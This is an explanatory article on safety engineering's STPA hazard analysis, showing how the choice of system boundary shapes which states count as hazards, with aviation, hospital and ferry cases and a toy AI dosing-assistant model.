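# How the system boundary decides what counts as a hazard, from safety engineering to AI

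## What do engineers mean by a hazard, a loss and a system boundary?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that deals with accidents before they happen. Analysts work out which states of a system, often one not yet built, could lead to death, damage or another outcome that the people concerned would not accept. Designers then try to rule those states out. American aerospace engineers developed the approach in the 1950s for military aircraft and ballistic missiles, and engineers now apply it to chemical plants, trains, medical pumps and software.

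Pilots may call a mountain or a storm a hazard, meaning something an aircraft could run into. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the word more strictly, to mean a state of the system being analyzed. If that system is the aircraft, a storm is not a hazard, because it is outside the system. Engineers therefore have to decide where the system ends, which they call the system boundary, before they can identify its hazards. The boundary is easy to set for a pump but harder for an AI model that only returns text, where any harm comes from what a person does next.

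Leveson's definitions are part of a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and appear in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practitioners. Other organizations word the definitions differently. Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards for such systems, using the same definition of a hazard.

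### Losses, hazards and the environment

A loss involves something that the stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose. Most lists start with death and injury, but a polluted river, a failed mission, a leak of private data or a ruined reputation can also count. Other industries use the terms accident, mishap or adverse event. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) reproduces the losses that engineers listed for a probe to an icy moon of an outer planet. One, which injures nobody, is that microbes from Earth reach the moon and a later mission mistakes them for native life. The managers, customers and regulators with a stake in the system decide which losses matter, and every later result of the analysis has to trace back to one of those losses.

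A system is a set of components that act together towards some goal. Its environment is whatever lies outside the boundary and can still affect how things turn out. At any moment the system is in some state, which is a description of the properties that matter: for an airport, say, where the aircraft are and whether they are loading, taxiing or landing. With those words in place the central definition is short. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. Leveson also writes it as a sum:

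Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

The handbook's example is a nuclear power plant. For people to die of a radiation leak, the plant has to release radioactive material, a city has to be near enough, and the wind has to blow toward it. The plant's engineers can do nothing about the wind and perhaps nothing about where the city is, but they can do a great deal about the release. So the release is the hazard, the wind and the city are part of the environment, and the deaths are the loss.

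Leveson and Thomas list hazards and losses separately because a loss may depend on things the designer controls only partly or not at all. An engineer who had to guarantee "no deaths" would be responsible for things like the weather. Thomas writes in *Introduction to STPA* (2020), a set of teaching slides, that a loss may involve factors outside our control, while a hazard is "something we can control in the design".

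The choice of losses shapes the list of hazards. Thomas's slides give three hazards for a nuclear plant: it releases radioactive material, it operates outside its limits, and it is shut down. Shutdown is on the list because the stakeholders counted loss of power generation among their losses, even though most people would want a plant in trouble to shut down.

### Three criteria

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state or condition of the system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something the designers want to prevent.

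The first criterion excludes both environmental states and component faults. Bad weather is a state of the environment, so the handbook replaces it with the aircraft suffering harm from bad weather. Designers can address that by routing the aircraft around the storm or building it to withstand one. A hydraulic leak is a fault in one component, and at most a cause of a hazard. Analysts keep causes off the list because listing them can narrow the analysis. If the list includes "brake failure", analysts will look for ways brakes fail and may never ask how an aircraft with working brakes could fail to stop.

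The important word in the second criterion is "some". If a chemical plant releases toxic gas on a day when the wind carries it away from everybody, the release is still a hazard, because on another day the same gas would have reached a town. Leveson calls a hazard without a loss an incident. The analyst does not ask how likely the bad wind is. Leveson argues for leaving likelihood out because nobody can know it before a detailed design exists, and because she has seen teams on real projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there was a plausible way for them to happen.

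On its own, though, the second criterion would admit almost any state, because almost any state leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. An aircraft in flight, for example, could crash in a worst-case environment. The third criterion excludes flight as a hazard because aircraft are built to fly, and the only way to prevent it would be to stop building them. For an air traffic control system, the hazard is therefore that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, not that both are in the sky. Similarly, an aircraft has to slow down on the runway when it lands, so the hazard is being unable to slow down. Leveson says the aim is to leave out any state that the system must normally be in to do its job.

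### From a hazard to a constraint

Once the analysts have a hazard, they get a safety constraint by turning it round. The handbook's standard example runs as follows.

- Hazard: "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight."
- Constraint: "Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects."

Each hazard names a system, an unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to. The corresponding constraint names the same system, replaces the unsafe condition with the one to enforce, and links back to the hazard. A second form of constraint applies when prevention fails: if aircraft violate the minimum separation, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Neither form mentions equipment. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing "install a collision avoidance system" at this stage, because naming a solution tends to keep people from thinking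 of better ones.

The inversion is mechanical, but the resulting constraints can conflict. Inverting the shutdown entry from Thomas's slides produces a constraint that the plant must keep running, while the entry about radioactive release may at times require it to stop. Leveson treats finding such conflicts while the design can still change as one of the important steps.

### The four steps of STPA

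The first step covers everything described so far. The analysts agree on the losses with the stakeholders, decide what the system is and where its boundary is, write down the hazards and invert them into constraints. They usually list no more than seven to ten hazards, and split a hazard into finer ones if needed. One of the handbook's hazards for aircraft is coming too close to other objects on the ground. One of the finer hazards under it is insufficient deceleration after landing, which the handbook uses as its example in the remaining steps.

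In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and which information comes back. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that gives commands, which STPA calls control actions, to some process. It chooses them using a process model, its beliefs about the state of the thing it controls, which it updates through feedback. A thermostat is a simple example. It has a temperature range to maintain, a sensor reading as feedback, a stored value for how warm the room is, and a command for hot or cool air. Aviation has several layers of control. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts, so the crew is both a controller and controlled. For braking, the crew sets a brake control unit, which works the wheel brakes and receives readings of wheel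 speed and of the weight on the wheels. An arrow on the diagram means only that a command can be sent, and the receiver may not follow it.

In the third step, the analysts go through the commands one at a time and ask when each would be unsafe. A command can lead to a hazard if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the control unit's automatic braking function can fail to brake during the landing roll, brake during a normal takeoff, brake too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Each entry has to state its context, because whether braking is safe depends on the situation, and engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. The analysts also ignore safeguards at this step. They keep "fails to brake on landing"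 in the table even though the pilots could brake by hand, because in the worst case the pilots do not manage it in time.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why any of this would happen. In some, the control unit gives an unsafe command because it loses power, follows a flawed algorithm or has a wrong process model. Suppose the wheels skim over water on a wet runway without turning properly. The unit receives too low a wheel speed, its process model still shows the aircraft in the air, and it does not brake. In other scenarios, the command is correct but does not have the intended effect, because the hydraulic pressure is too low or the aircraft slides even though the brakes grip. The first criterion kept rain off the hazard list, but rain can still be part of a loss scenario, so drawing a tight boundary does not mean ignoring what lies outside it. The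 handbook describes a real landing in which the wheels hydroplaned, the software did not register that the aircraft was down and so prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

No part of that aircraft had broken. Leveson treats safety as a matter of control rather than component reliability, because parts that all meet their specifications can still interact in ways that destroy the system. The Mars Polar Lander was lost this way when its software mistook a spurious signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres up. More reliable legs or software would have done the same thing. The engineers lacked a constraint on how the two behaved together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the point to AI systems, which may operate exactly as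 trained and still lead to hazards.

### Who draws the boundary

All four steps depend on the system boundary, which the analyst draws in the first step. Nothing in the physical world dictates where it goes. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction, a model in the mind of the viewer. In their example, an airline sees an airport as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways for taking on and discharging passengers, while the shopkeepers in the terminal see shops and customers. Both views are correct, but because the airline and the shopkeepers have different purposes, they include different components and would describe the airport's state differently.

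Leveson goes further and calls the choice arbitrary, because whoever defines the system can put its boundary anywhere. But some choices are more useful than others, and she advises including the conditions related to the accident that the designer has some control over. This is because designers are supposed to eliminate or control the hazards they list, and they can do that only with things they can change. If a nuclear plant's engineers drew the boundary around the whole region, their system would include the wind, which they can't control.

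Software may have no physical edge, such as a fence or a hull, to suggest where the system boundary lies. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to STPA for software projects, describes the boundary as an arbitrary construct made for the analysis, which need not match any separation between running processes or program files. The processor and operating system a program depends on may both lie outside the boundary, in the program's environment. In some cases, according to the glossary, the boundary marks only a division of responsibility.

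## Must a hazard lie within the designer's control?

Leveson's definition of a hazard does not require that the designers be able to control it, and neither do the main alternative definitions. Her definition does suggest this requirement when it is read together with her advice on drawing the system boundary.

### The definitions compared

Leveson's older wording is in her 1995 textbook *Safeware*. Ladkin (1998), a specialist in the causes of accidents, quotes it in a critique and takes it as Leveson's best reading of how engineers used the word "hazard". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, applies to American defense systems. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for committees that write safety requirements into international standards.

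Some engineers, notably in European railway signalling, place the hazard at the system boundary, where the system's behaviour begins to affect the outside world. On that view, a signal showing green on an occupied line is the hazard, the faulty relay behind it is a cause, and the collision is a consequence. Ladkin's later chapter *Definitions and Terminology* allows a hazard to lie on either side of the boundary.

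| Definition | What a hazard is | Link to harm | Role of the environment | Designer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson, *Safeware* (1995) | A state or set of conditions of a system or object | Leads "inevitably" to an accident | Supplies the other conditions needed | Not mentioned |
| Leveson and Thomas (2018) | A system state or set of conditions | Will lead to a loss | A particular set of worst-case conditions | Not mentioned, but appears in the advice around the definition |
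| Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882E (2012) | "A real or potential condition" | Could lead to an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | A potential source | Of harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hazards at the boundary | A condition where the system meets its environment | Could lead to an accident | Begins where the hazard appears | Not mentioned |
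| *Definitions and Terminology* | A state, event or process of the system, its environment or both | Substantially raises risk, with an accident still less than certain | Can contain the hazard | Not mentioned |

In 1995, Leveson treated the worst case as part of a hazard's severity, which she defined as the worst accident that could follow with the environment in its most unfavourable state. By 2018, she had moved the worst case into the definition of a hazard and removed the word "inevitably". She had also dropped likelihood, which in 1995 was one of a hazard's two characteristics.

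Guide 51 has the widest definition, under which any potential source of harm is a hazard. A storm, a blade and a bottle of acid all qualify, whoever controls them. This is close to everyday usage. Ladkin gives the example of a driver who sees a football bounce into the road with a child running after it, and calls that a hazard. For Leveson, the hazard would have to be something about the car, such as moving too fast to stop in time.

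### What the military standard covers

Leveson's condition that a hazard must lie within the designer's control does not come from the American military standard. The Department of Defense definition, numbered 3.2.14 in the 2012 text, refers to neither the designer's control nor a worst-case environment. Taken alone, it would count a thunderstorm as a hazard, since a thunderstorm is a real condition that could lead to a crash.

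The limits come from the rest of the standard, which covers hazards "as they apply to" systems, equipment and infrastructure. The Department defines a system broadly, to include personnel, data and services as well as hardware and software, working together to perform a function "within a stated environment". A program looking for hazards must examine the system's intended use, its operational environment and its interfaces, including those with people. It must also consider the users' physical characteristics, knowledge and skills, and possible effects on the public. The analysis therefore includes a pilot's likely mistakes, even if the aircraft's designers say they cannot control pilots.

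Leveson assumes the worst environment, whereas the Department assesses probability. A program rates the mishap that each hazard could cause on four levels of severity and six of probability. A mishap that could kill someone is a Serious risk if its probability is "remote" and a Medium risk if it is "improbable", generally less than one in a million. Favourable surroundings can therefore lower a hazard's rank, but it still counts as a hazard. Only the sixth probability level, "eliminated", means that the hazard is gone, and the Department doesn't let programs reach that level through training, warnings or protective equipment.

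The Department has amended this text but has not replaced it. It issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 to add the protection of civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the edits, which include a definition of civilian harm and some minor clarifications but no change to the definition of a hazard. That definition is probably now numbered 3.2.15, because *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) places the definition of civilian harm at 3.2.4.

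Revision F of MIL-STD-882 was still only a possibility in October 2024. A technical group had found 62 gaps in revision E, and DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Air Force would write the next revision if a joint working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still listed Change 1 as the current version in June 2026, and an Air Force supplement from May 2026 also cites it.

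### What "some control" can mean

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas mention control in the text around the definition of a hazard. They say it is most useful to include in the system the parts "over which the system designers have some control". When they explain the first criterion, they contrast states of the system with environmental states outside the designer's control. In a box of tips for reviewing a finished list of hazards, they ask for hazards that designers and operators can control or manage.

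Control therefore determines where the boundary goes, which in turn determines what can be a hazard. An analyst who follows the advice will end up with hazards that somebody can act on. One who draws the boundary differently ignores a recommendation about usefulness without violating the definition. Ladkin likewise separates the definition of a hazard from what he calls the "boundary assumption", that analysts place the boundary according to what they can more or less control.

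The handbook draws the system boundary around whatever the designers have "some" control over, but it also places things under "only partial control" in the environment. Partial control is some control, so the same thing could be placed on either side of the boundary.

The city near the nuclear plant is an example. Whoever picks the site can't move the city but can decide how far from it to build the plant. Engineers who join the project later can't change that distance.

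Ladkin gives the example of an airport, where staff can clear snow, water and debris from a runway, or send traffic elsewhere until they have done so. This makes the runway's condition a sensible part of the system. They can do nothing about the weather except wait. Here control means being able to change a condition after it has arisen, and it belongs more to the people who run the airport than to those who designed it, since operators may routinely fix conditions that no designer can. The handbook is also ambiguous about whose control counts, because its boundary advice refers to designers and its review tip adds operators.

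In the handbook's introduction, Leveson goes much further and interprets control "broadly" to include design and manufacturing, but also maintenance, regulation, culture, insurance, the courts and self-interest. She writes that the incentives in an organisation or a society can partly control human behaviour. If that counts as "some control", few human actions are wholly outside control.

One of the handbook's examples, from Ioana Koglbauer at the University of Graz, shows how design can control behaviour that seems to be up to the user. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the pedals were the same parts as in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small downward pitch of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, and without that cue they braked harder and for longer. The designers could not directly control how hard the pilots braked,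 but they did control the feedback the pilots were responding to.

### For and against a control condition

The argument for limiting hazards to what designers can control is that someone can then act on every hazard on the list. Designers turn each hazard into a constraint, and nobody can enforce a constraint on conditions such as the wind.

The condition also excludes less than it seems to, because a danger outside the system often has a counterpart inside it. Ladkin points out that the child and the football would not lead to an accident if the car were moving at a thousandth of a kilometre per hour. The driver can't control the child but can control the car's speed, which matters just as much to the outcome. Similarly, he writes, engineers can build an aircraft to detect a mountain and fly above it. He regards the choice of which side to call the hazard as a matter of naming, as long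 as the analysis considers both.

The argument against requiring hazards to be within the designer's control is that control depends partly on the analyst's judgement, and the analyst may have reasons to judge it narrowly. If a danger would be expensive to deal with, the cheapest option is to declare it outside the designer's control. It then counts as part of the environment and comes off the list of hazards without anyone having to argue that it is harmless.

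Leveson and Thomas's method has some protection against this. Stakeholders choose the losses without regard to control, and every hazard must trace to a loss, so a loss with no hazard attached would stand out in a review. A single omission is easier to miss, because "loss of life" will usually have several hazards leading to it, and a reviewer who sees four may not notice that a fifth is missing. The handbook has a tip about documenting excluded losses but no matching tip about conditions left outside the boundary. Adding one would be an easy improvement.

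Another of the handbook's cases shows how a danger that arises between two organisations can be missed. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's motion set off the devices. The cars could not be driven off at the port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

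Ferry engineers had no control over the electronics in rental cars, and the rental company had no control over ferries. But the company could still have listed a hazard within its own control, a car that disables itself when it needs to be driven. To identify it, the company only had to consider a wide enough range of surroundings in which its cars might be used. Properly applied, the control condition would have kept this hazard on the list, whereas dismissing ferries as outside the company's business would have removed it.

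### Control and responsibility

The Eclipse glossary remarks that a boundary may mark only a division of responsibility, which suggests drawing it by responsibility instead of control. People often have one without the other. Control over something is the ability to change it, while responsibility for it is a duty to deal with it and to answer for what happens.

The rental company controlled the anti-theft device but presumably had no duty to keep the ferries moving. Pilots have a duty to stop the aircraft after landing, but they can lack control over the systems they need to do it. In a 2012 landing at Moscow described in the handbook, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy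 as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. The aircraft's designers had set the logic that decided whether the reversers would work.

People can also be responsible for something that nobody controls. Ladkin recalls an accident at Dallas–Fort Worth in the 1980s, in which a storm on the approach path grew from Level 2 to Level 4 while a weather observer was in the bathroom. Pilots are supposed to avoid storms of Level 4 and above. This one destroyed an airliner that flew into it. The observer could not control the storm but was responsible for watching it, and those observations gave the air traffic system what control it had over which aircraft went near.

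The Department of Defense deals with responsibility separately. When a program cannot eliminate a hazard, the department's standard requires it to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance permit. An official with the right authority must formally accept the remaining risk before the program exposes anyone to it. If that risk is High or Serious, a representative of the users must first concur. If field reports later show that a risk is higher than the program had thought, or reveal a new hazard, the official must decide again.

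Under this arrangement, somebody must sign for a danger the designers can't control, rather than leave it out. The signature may become a formality, and accepting a risk on paper protects no one. But it does leave a record of the danger and who accepted it, which would be missing if the analyst silently drew the boundary to exclude it. An analyst could combine the two approaches by limiting the hazard list to things the designers can act on, as Leveson advises, and keeping a second list of dangers outside the boundary, with an owner for each.

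### Ladkin's counterexample

Ladkin objects to the *Safeware* definitions for a different reason. He questions whether a state of the system alone can do what engineers need a "hazard" to do. He tests the definitions on a very simple example with three objects, x, y and z, each of which has the value 1, 2 or 3. At each step, one object's value rises by 1, and every possible move is equally likely. The system consists of x and y, and z is its environment.

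Three digits describe the whole situation, so 112 means that x and y are at 1 and z is at 2. The system starts with x and y at 1, and z is equally likely to start at any of its values. The goal is for y to reach 3 while x is still at 1. The only loss is the state 123.

Suppose x is at 1 and y is at 2, which Ladkin writes as (12-). If z moves to 3, the loss happens, so (12-) is a hazard. The starting state (11-) isn't a hazard under the 1995 definition, because no environment makes the loss inevitable from there. Even with z already at 3, the next move might raise x instead of y, and after that the loss is impossible. But 113 can also turn into 123 in one move, so the system can have an accident without first being in a hazardous state.

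This is the more common way for the loss to happen. Ladkin's figures are:

- loss by way of the hazard (12-): 5/81, or about 6%
- loss directly from 113: 13/54, or about 24%
- loss by either route: 49/162, or about 30%

Roughly four in five losses therefore occur without a prior hazard, so estimating the risk by adding up hazards would miss most of it.

He also argues that the numbers cannot be combined as *Safeware* describes, with risk coming from the likelihood of the hazard and the likelihood that the hazard leads to an accident. The chance of entering (12-) is 7/27, so the second likelihood would have to be 5/21 for the product to be 5/81. He rejects 5/21 because no path, state or transition in his diagram could have a probability whose denominator has a factor of 7.

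This part of the critique is mistaken. The chance of a loss is 1/9 if the system enters the hazard when z is at 1, and 1/3 if it enters when z is at 2. The average of these, weighted by how often each case happens, is exactly 5/21, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The calculation does show that the danger of a hazard depends on the state of the environment when the system enters the hazard.

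One of the ways out Ladkin considers is to replace "inevitably" with a threshold of likelihood. If the threshold is low, every state from which an accident is possible becomes a hazard, and if it is high, the accident from 113 still comes from a state that isn't a hazard. John McDermid, another safety researcher, had said on a mailing list that nobody can define these terms precisely. Ladkin answers that engineers would then be relying on an art and would need guidelines for it, which could themselves serve as a definition. The 2018 wording leaves out "inevitably", but the problem remains because a hazard still "will lead to a loss" in the worst environment, and (11-) need not lead to one.

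The objection about missed accidents is serious if the hazard list is used to calculate risk. It is weaker if the list is used to write constraints, because the loss can only occur with x at 1 and y at 2, so a system that never entered (12-) would never suffer it. But this system can't reach its goal without passing through (12-). Leveson and Thomas exclude states that a system must normally be in to do its job, so their criteria remove (12-) from the list too, leaving no hazards even though the system has a 30% chance of loss.

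The designer would want to prevent y being at 2 while z is at 3. That combination is a relation between the system and its environment, and engineers already write hazards of this kind. One of the handbook's examples is a vehicle that fails to keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles. The designer controls the vehicle but not the terrain, and control of the vehicle is enough. In Ladkin's system, a designer who could time the moves of y would not start when z was already at 3, and otherwise would try to get y past 2 before z reached 3.

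His later definition, in which a hazard can belong to the system, the environment or both, covers such combinations directly, but someone must still judge how much extra risk counts as substantial. In the same chapter he considers a variant close to the handbook's, in which a hazard is anything that would suffice for an accident in some plausible environment. He objects that this would make an airliner's routine flight a hazard, because a strong enough storm could bring the aircraft down. Leveson and Thomas's exclusion of normal operating states answers that objection, but it also leaves his small system with no hazards.

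## What happens to a hazard when the boundary is moved?

### A ferry deck and a drug cabinet

The rental cars that disabled themselves on the Washington ferries posed a different hazard for each organisation involved. If the system is a single car, the hazard is that it disables itself when somebody needs to drive it, and a ferry is one of many places this could happen. If the system is the ferry, the hazard is that the crew cannot clear the car deck in port, and the cars and their electronics are part of the environment. An analyst who drew one boundary around both could describe the hazard more exactly, as cars with this device standing on a moving deck with their engines off, and would have more ways to prevent it. For example, the rental company could let drivers switch the device off, or the ferry crew could ask about it at boarding.

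The choice of boundary can also affect whether people call a system safe. Wears and Cook, in *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*, describe a hospital that kept nearly all its drugs in computer-controlled cabinets. Outside the emergency department, a cabinet released a drug only if a pharmacist had approved the order. When the hospital's information system crashed, pharmacy operators began switching this check off. This required the pharmacy's computer to exchange messages with every cabinet about every item in it, which left the cabinets too busy to respond. The operators had assumed the emergency department would be unaffected, because its cabinets did not use the check. But a nurse there, who needed drugs for a patient in severe respiratory distress, found an unresponsive keyboard and the message "Printer not available". Colleagues found some of the drugs elsewhere in the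 department, and a pharmacist had runners bring others from the main pharmacy one floor below. The patient had all her medication about half an hour after the emergency began, and went home eight days later.

According to *Setting a Safety Boundary*, an introduction for engineers, the medical staff and the managers disagreed about this incident because they drew the boundary in different places. The staff counted only the cabinets, which had nearly killed a patient, while the managers included the staff in the system and concluded that it had saved her. Wears and Cook do not discuss boundaries, but they report a similar split. Some people in the hospital thought the incident showed that the system was safe, while nurses stopped trusting the cabinets and began hoarding drugs. The hoarding undermined inventory control, one of the main reasons for having the cabinets.

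The difference in boundary may explain the disagreement, but it does not make the managers right. With the staff inside the system, the hazard is that the hospital cannot get an urgent drug to a patient in time, and that could still happen. The staff might have found nothing, or the pharmacist might have been busy with another emergency. One rescue shows only that this failure did not end in a death. The managers' boundary does give the hospital more to work with, because it includes the staff's improvising, which the hospital can support. Wears and Cook suggest, for instance, that better planning might have led the hospital to stock more drugs on its emergency carts.

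*Setting a Safety Boundary* also points out that neither group said whether the patient was inside the system, and considers it fairly sensible to leave her out when assessing a drug cabinet. But her condition still matters, because it determines how long a delay she can survive. The hospital's planners had considered that a cabinet might break down, but worried little because most drugs are not urgent and the emergency carts held what staff need for a cardiac arrest. They did not think of a patient who was not yet in cardiac arrest but needed other drugs within minutes. In effect, they had excluded the environment in which the cabinets were dangerous.

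### Hazards of a larger system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses a chemical plant to explain how the boundary determines the hazard. As with the nuclear plant, she draws the boundary around the plant and calls a chemical release the hazard. Local government may have some control over what lies outside, such as where people live and how well the community prepares for emergencies. People may also move closer to the plant for work or cheap land. The designers still have to give the community the information it needs to plan for an emergency.

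She also thinks that somebody should analyze the plant and its surroundings together. That larger system, she writes, has more potential hazards and more ways to prevent them. A local authority can use zoning laws to keep houses and plants apart, and can arrange evacuation and medical treatment.

Analyzing only one part of a system can make hazards more expensive to prevent. In Leveson's example, engineers might be able to control a spacecraft launch hazard through the spacecraft's design, the launch site, the launch procedures, the launch control system or some combination. If they draw the boundary around the spacecraft alone, they may have to compromise its design to control a hazard that a change in procedure could have fixed. She recommends analyzing the larger system first and then giving the designers of each part the requirements that apply to it.

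It is less clear what she means by more hazards. She might mean that the larger system contains dangers the smaller one did not, or that the analyst is describing the same dangers in more detail.

### A model with a movable boundary

Two published attempts to put STPA into mathematical form both take the definition of what is unsafe as given, so they do not settle this question. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, breaks a hazardous command into four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command itself, and the context. For example, a train door controller might give the "open" command while the train is moving. The context can include variables from both the system and the environment, and Thomas does not separate the two.

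In *FSTPA-I*, Asare, Lach and Stankovic describe a system's state as a list of variables, each with a few possible values. For a high-energy power source behind a door, the variables are whether the door is open and whether the power is on. The engineers supply the safety constraint that the power must be off unless the door is completely closed. The constraint does not mention whether anyone is near the door, because it is already written for the worst case, in which someone is.

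The following model is this reference's own. It describes the world at one moment as a pair (s, e), in which s is the state of the system and e is the state of the environment. L is the set of pairs that end in a loss. The analyst also decides which environments are admissible, meaning that they count as possible in the search for the worst case. The set of hazards, H, is then:

H = { s : (s, e) is in L for some admissible e }

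For a nuclear plant, s describes whether the plant is releasing radioactive material, and e describes the wind and the position of the nearest city. A release paired with wind blowing toward a nearby city is in L, so a release is in H. The formula covers only Leveson and Thomas's criterion that a hazard leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, not their requirement that a hazard be something to prevent.

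Now suppose that the environment has two parts, u and v, and the analyst moves u into the system. The losses and the admissible combinations of u and v stay the same. The two sets of hazards are:

- Narrow system: s is a hazard if (s, u, v) is in L for some admissible u and v.
- Wide system: (s, u) is a hazard if (s, u, v) is in L for some v that is admissible together with u.

Deleting u from every wide hazard leaves exactly the set of narrow hazards. Mathematicians call this a projection. If s is a narrow hazard, then by definition some admissible u and v make it end in a loss, so (s, u) is a wide hazard. Conversely, if (s, u) is a wide hazard, some admissible v makes it end in a loss, and the same u and v show that s is a narrow hazard.

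So widening the boundary splits hazards up but does not in itself create new danger. A single narrow hazard s may become several hazardous pairs, while other pairs containing the same s turn out to be safe. The list can get longer, as Leveson says, but each new entry is a more specific version of an old one. The constraints also become less strict, because the narrow constraint forbids s and the wide one forbids it only with certain values of u. Designers can then prevent a hazard by changing s, by changing u, or by keeping the two from coinciding.

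The proof still works if u depends on s, as it usually does when u is a person's response to a machine. The analyst then has to decide which combinations of s, u and v are admissible, instead of which combinations of u and v. Design can change the admissible set. For example, restoring the missing cue in the flight simulator would make pilots less likely to brake hard enough to break the pedals.

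These extra ways of preventing a hazard help only if the designers can influence u or the system can detect it. Otherwise, the system has to choose s without knowing which u it will meet, and the only choices sure to be safe are those that are safe for every admissible u. These are the same choices that the narrow analysis allows.

Widening the boundary also has a drawback, because it moves the hazard closer to the loss. If the analyst puts everything inside the boundary, no environment is left, and the hazards are the losses. The list of hazards is then accurate, but it gives no warning before a loss occurs. In Ladkin's example with x, y and z, moving z into the system would leave the loss itself, 123, as the only hazard.

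### Where new hazards come from

In the model, a new hazard can appear only if the analyst adds a loss or includes a previously excluded environment. Either change enlarges H or leaves it unchanged.

Thomas's analysis of train doors shows that adding a loss can create a new hazard even when the train and the system boundary stay the same. The accidents he considers are a person falling out of the train, being hit by a closing door, or being trapped inside during an emergency. Doors that stay shut at a routine stop cause none of these, so he does not count them as hazardous. He notes that they would be hazardous if the analysis also covered inconvenience to passengers.

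The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a safety analysis leaves out part of the environment that matters. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a flight-control function called MCAS operated when it should not have. The safety assessments behind the design had made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots in the accidents had responded differently. It added that US certification guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts going off at once.

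To fix this, the analysts needed to allow for pilots responding in ways they had not assumed, which they could have done with the pilots inside or outside the system boundary. If they had moved the pilots inside but kept the same assumption about how pilots respond, the projection result implies that they would have found the same dangerous aircraft states as before.

In practice, a wider boundary often does lead analysts to new hazards, because they also change other parts of the analysis. A larger system has more stakeholders, who may care about different losses. A ferry company, for example, cares about its timetable, which a car rental company has little reason to consider. Studying the ferry would also remind analysts that cars can move with their engines off. Leveson similarly warns about combining existing systems, since each may have been safe only in the surroundings its designers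 assumed. The hospital's pharmacy check and its emergency cabinets were such a combination.

### A dosing assistant

Suppose an AI assistant answers nurses' questions about drug doses. It can give a correct dose, give a wrong dose, or refuse to answer. The nurse can check the answer against another source, act on it at once, or misread it. The patient is robust or frail. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

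Assume that robust patients survive any mistake and that checking catches every error. A loss then occurs in three combinations, all with a frail patient:

- The assistant gives a wrong dose and the user acts on it.
- The assistant gives a wrong dose and the user misreads it.
- The assistant gives a correct dose and the user misreads it.

If we also assume that refusing harms no one, the hazards depend on what the analyst includes in the system and what behaviour they allow for.

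| Inside the boundary | User behaviour admitted | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | All three | 2 of 3 outputs: wrong dose, correct dose |
| Assistant | Checking and acting at once | 1 of 3 outputs: wrong dose |
| Assistant and user | All three | 3 of 9 pairs: wrong dose acted on, wrong dose misread, correct dose misread |
| Assistant and patient | All three | 2 of 6 pairs: wrong dose for a frail patient, correct dose for a frail patient |
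| Assistant, user and patient | All three | 3 of 18 combinations: the losses themselves |

If the system includes only the assistant and the analyst allows for every kind of user, stating the correct dose is a hazard because a user might misread it. The only safe output is then a refusal. If the analyst excludes misreading, stating the correct dose is no longer a hazard, even though the assistant and its users have not changed.

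With the user inside the system, there are three hazards, and deleting the user from each leaves the same two outputs as in the first row. The designers now have more options. Improving the assistant so that it never gives a wrong dose removes two of the hazards but not the misreading of a correct dose. Preventing misreading, perhaps by sending the dose straight to the pump, also removes two but leaves the wrong dose that a user acts on. Doing both removes all three. So does getting every user to check every answer, but only on the generous assumption that checking never fails.

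Including the patient instead of the user in the system suggests a different solution. The assistant could ask whether the patient is frail, refuse to answer if so, and otherwise give doses as before. This would be safe even if the designers had no influence over the nurses, as long as the answer about frailty was reliable. The solution therefore depends on which part of the environment the boundary includes, as well as how much.

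The fractions in the table don't measure risk. Hazards fall from two-thirds of the outputs to one-third of the pairs when the boundary is moved to include the user, but patients are just as safe as before. The model also doesn't include how often users misread a dose or the assistant gets one wrong.

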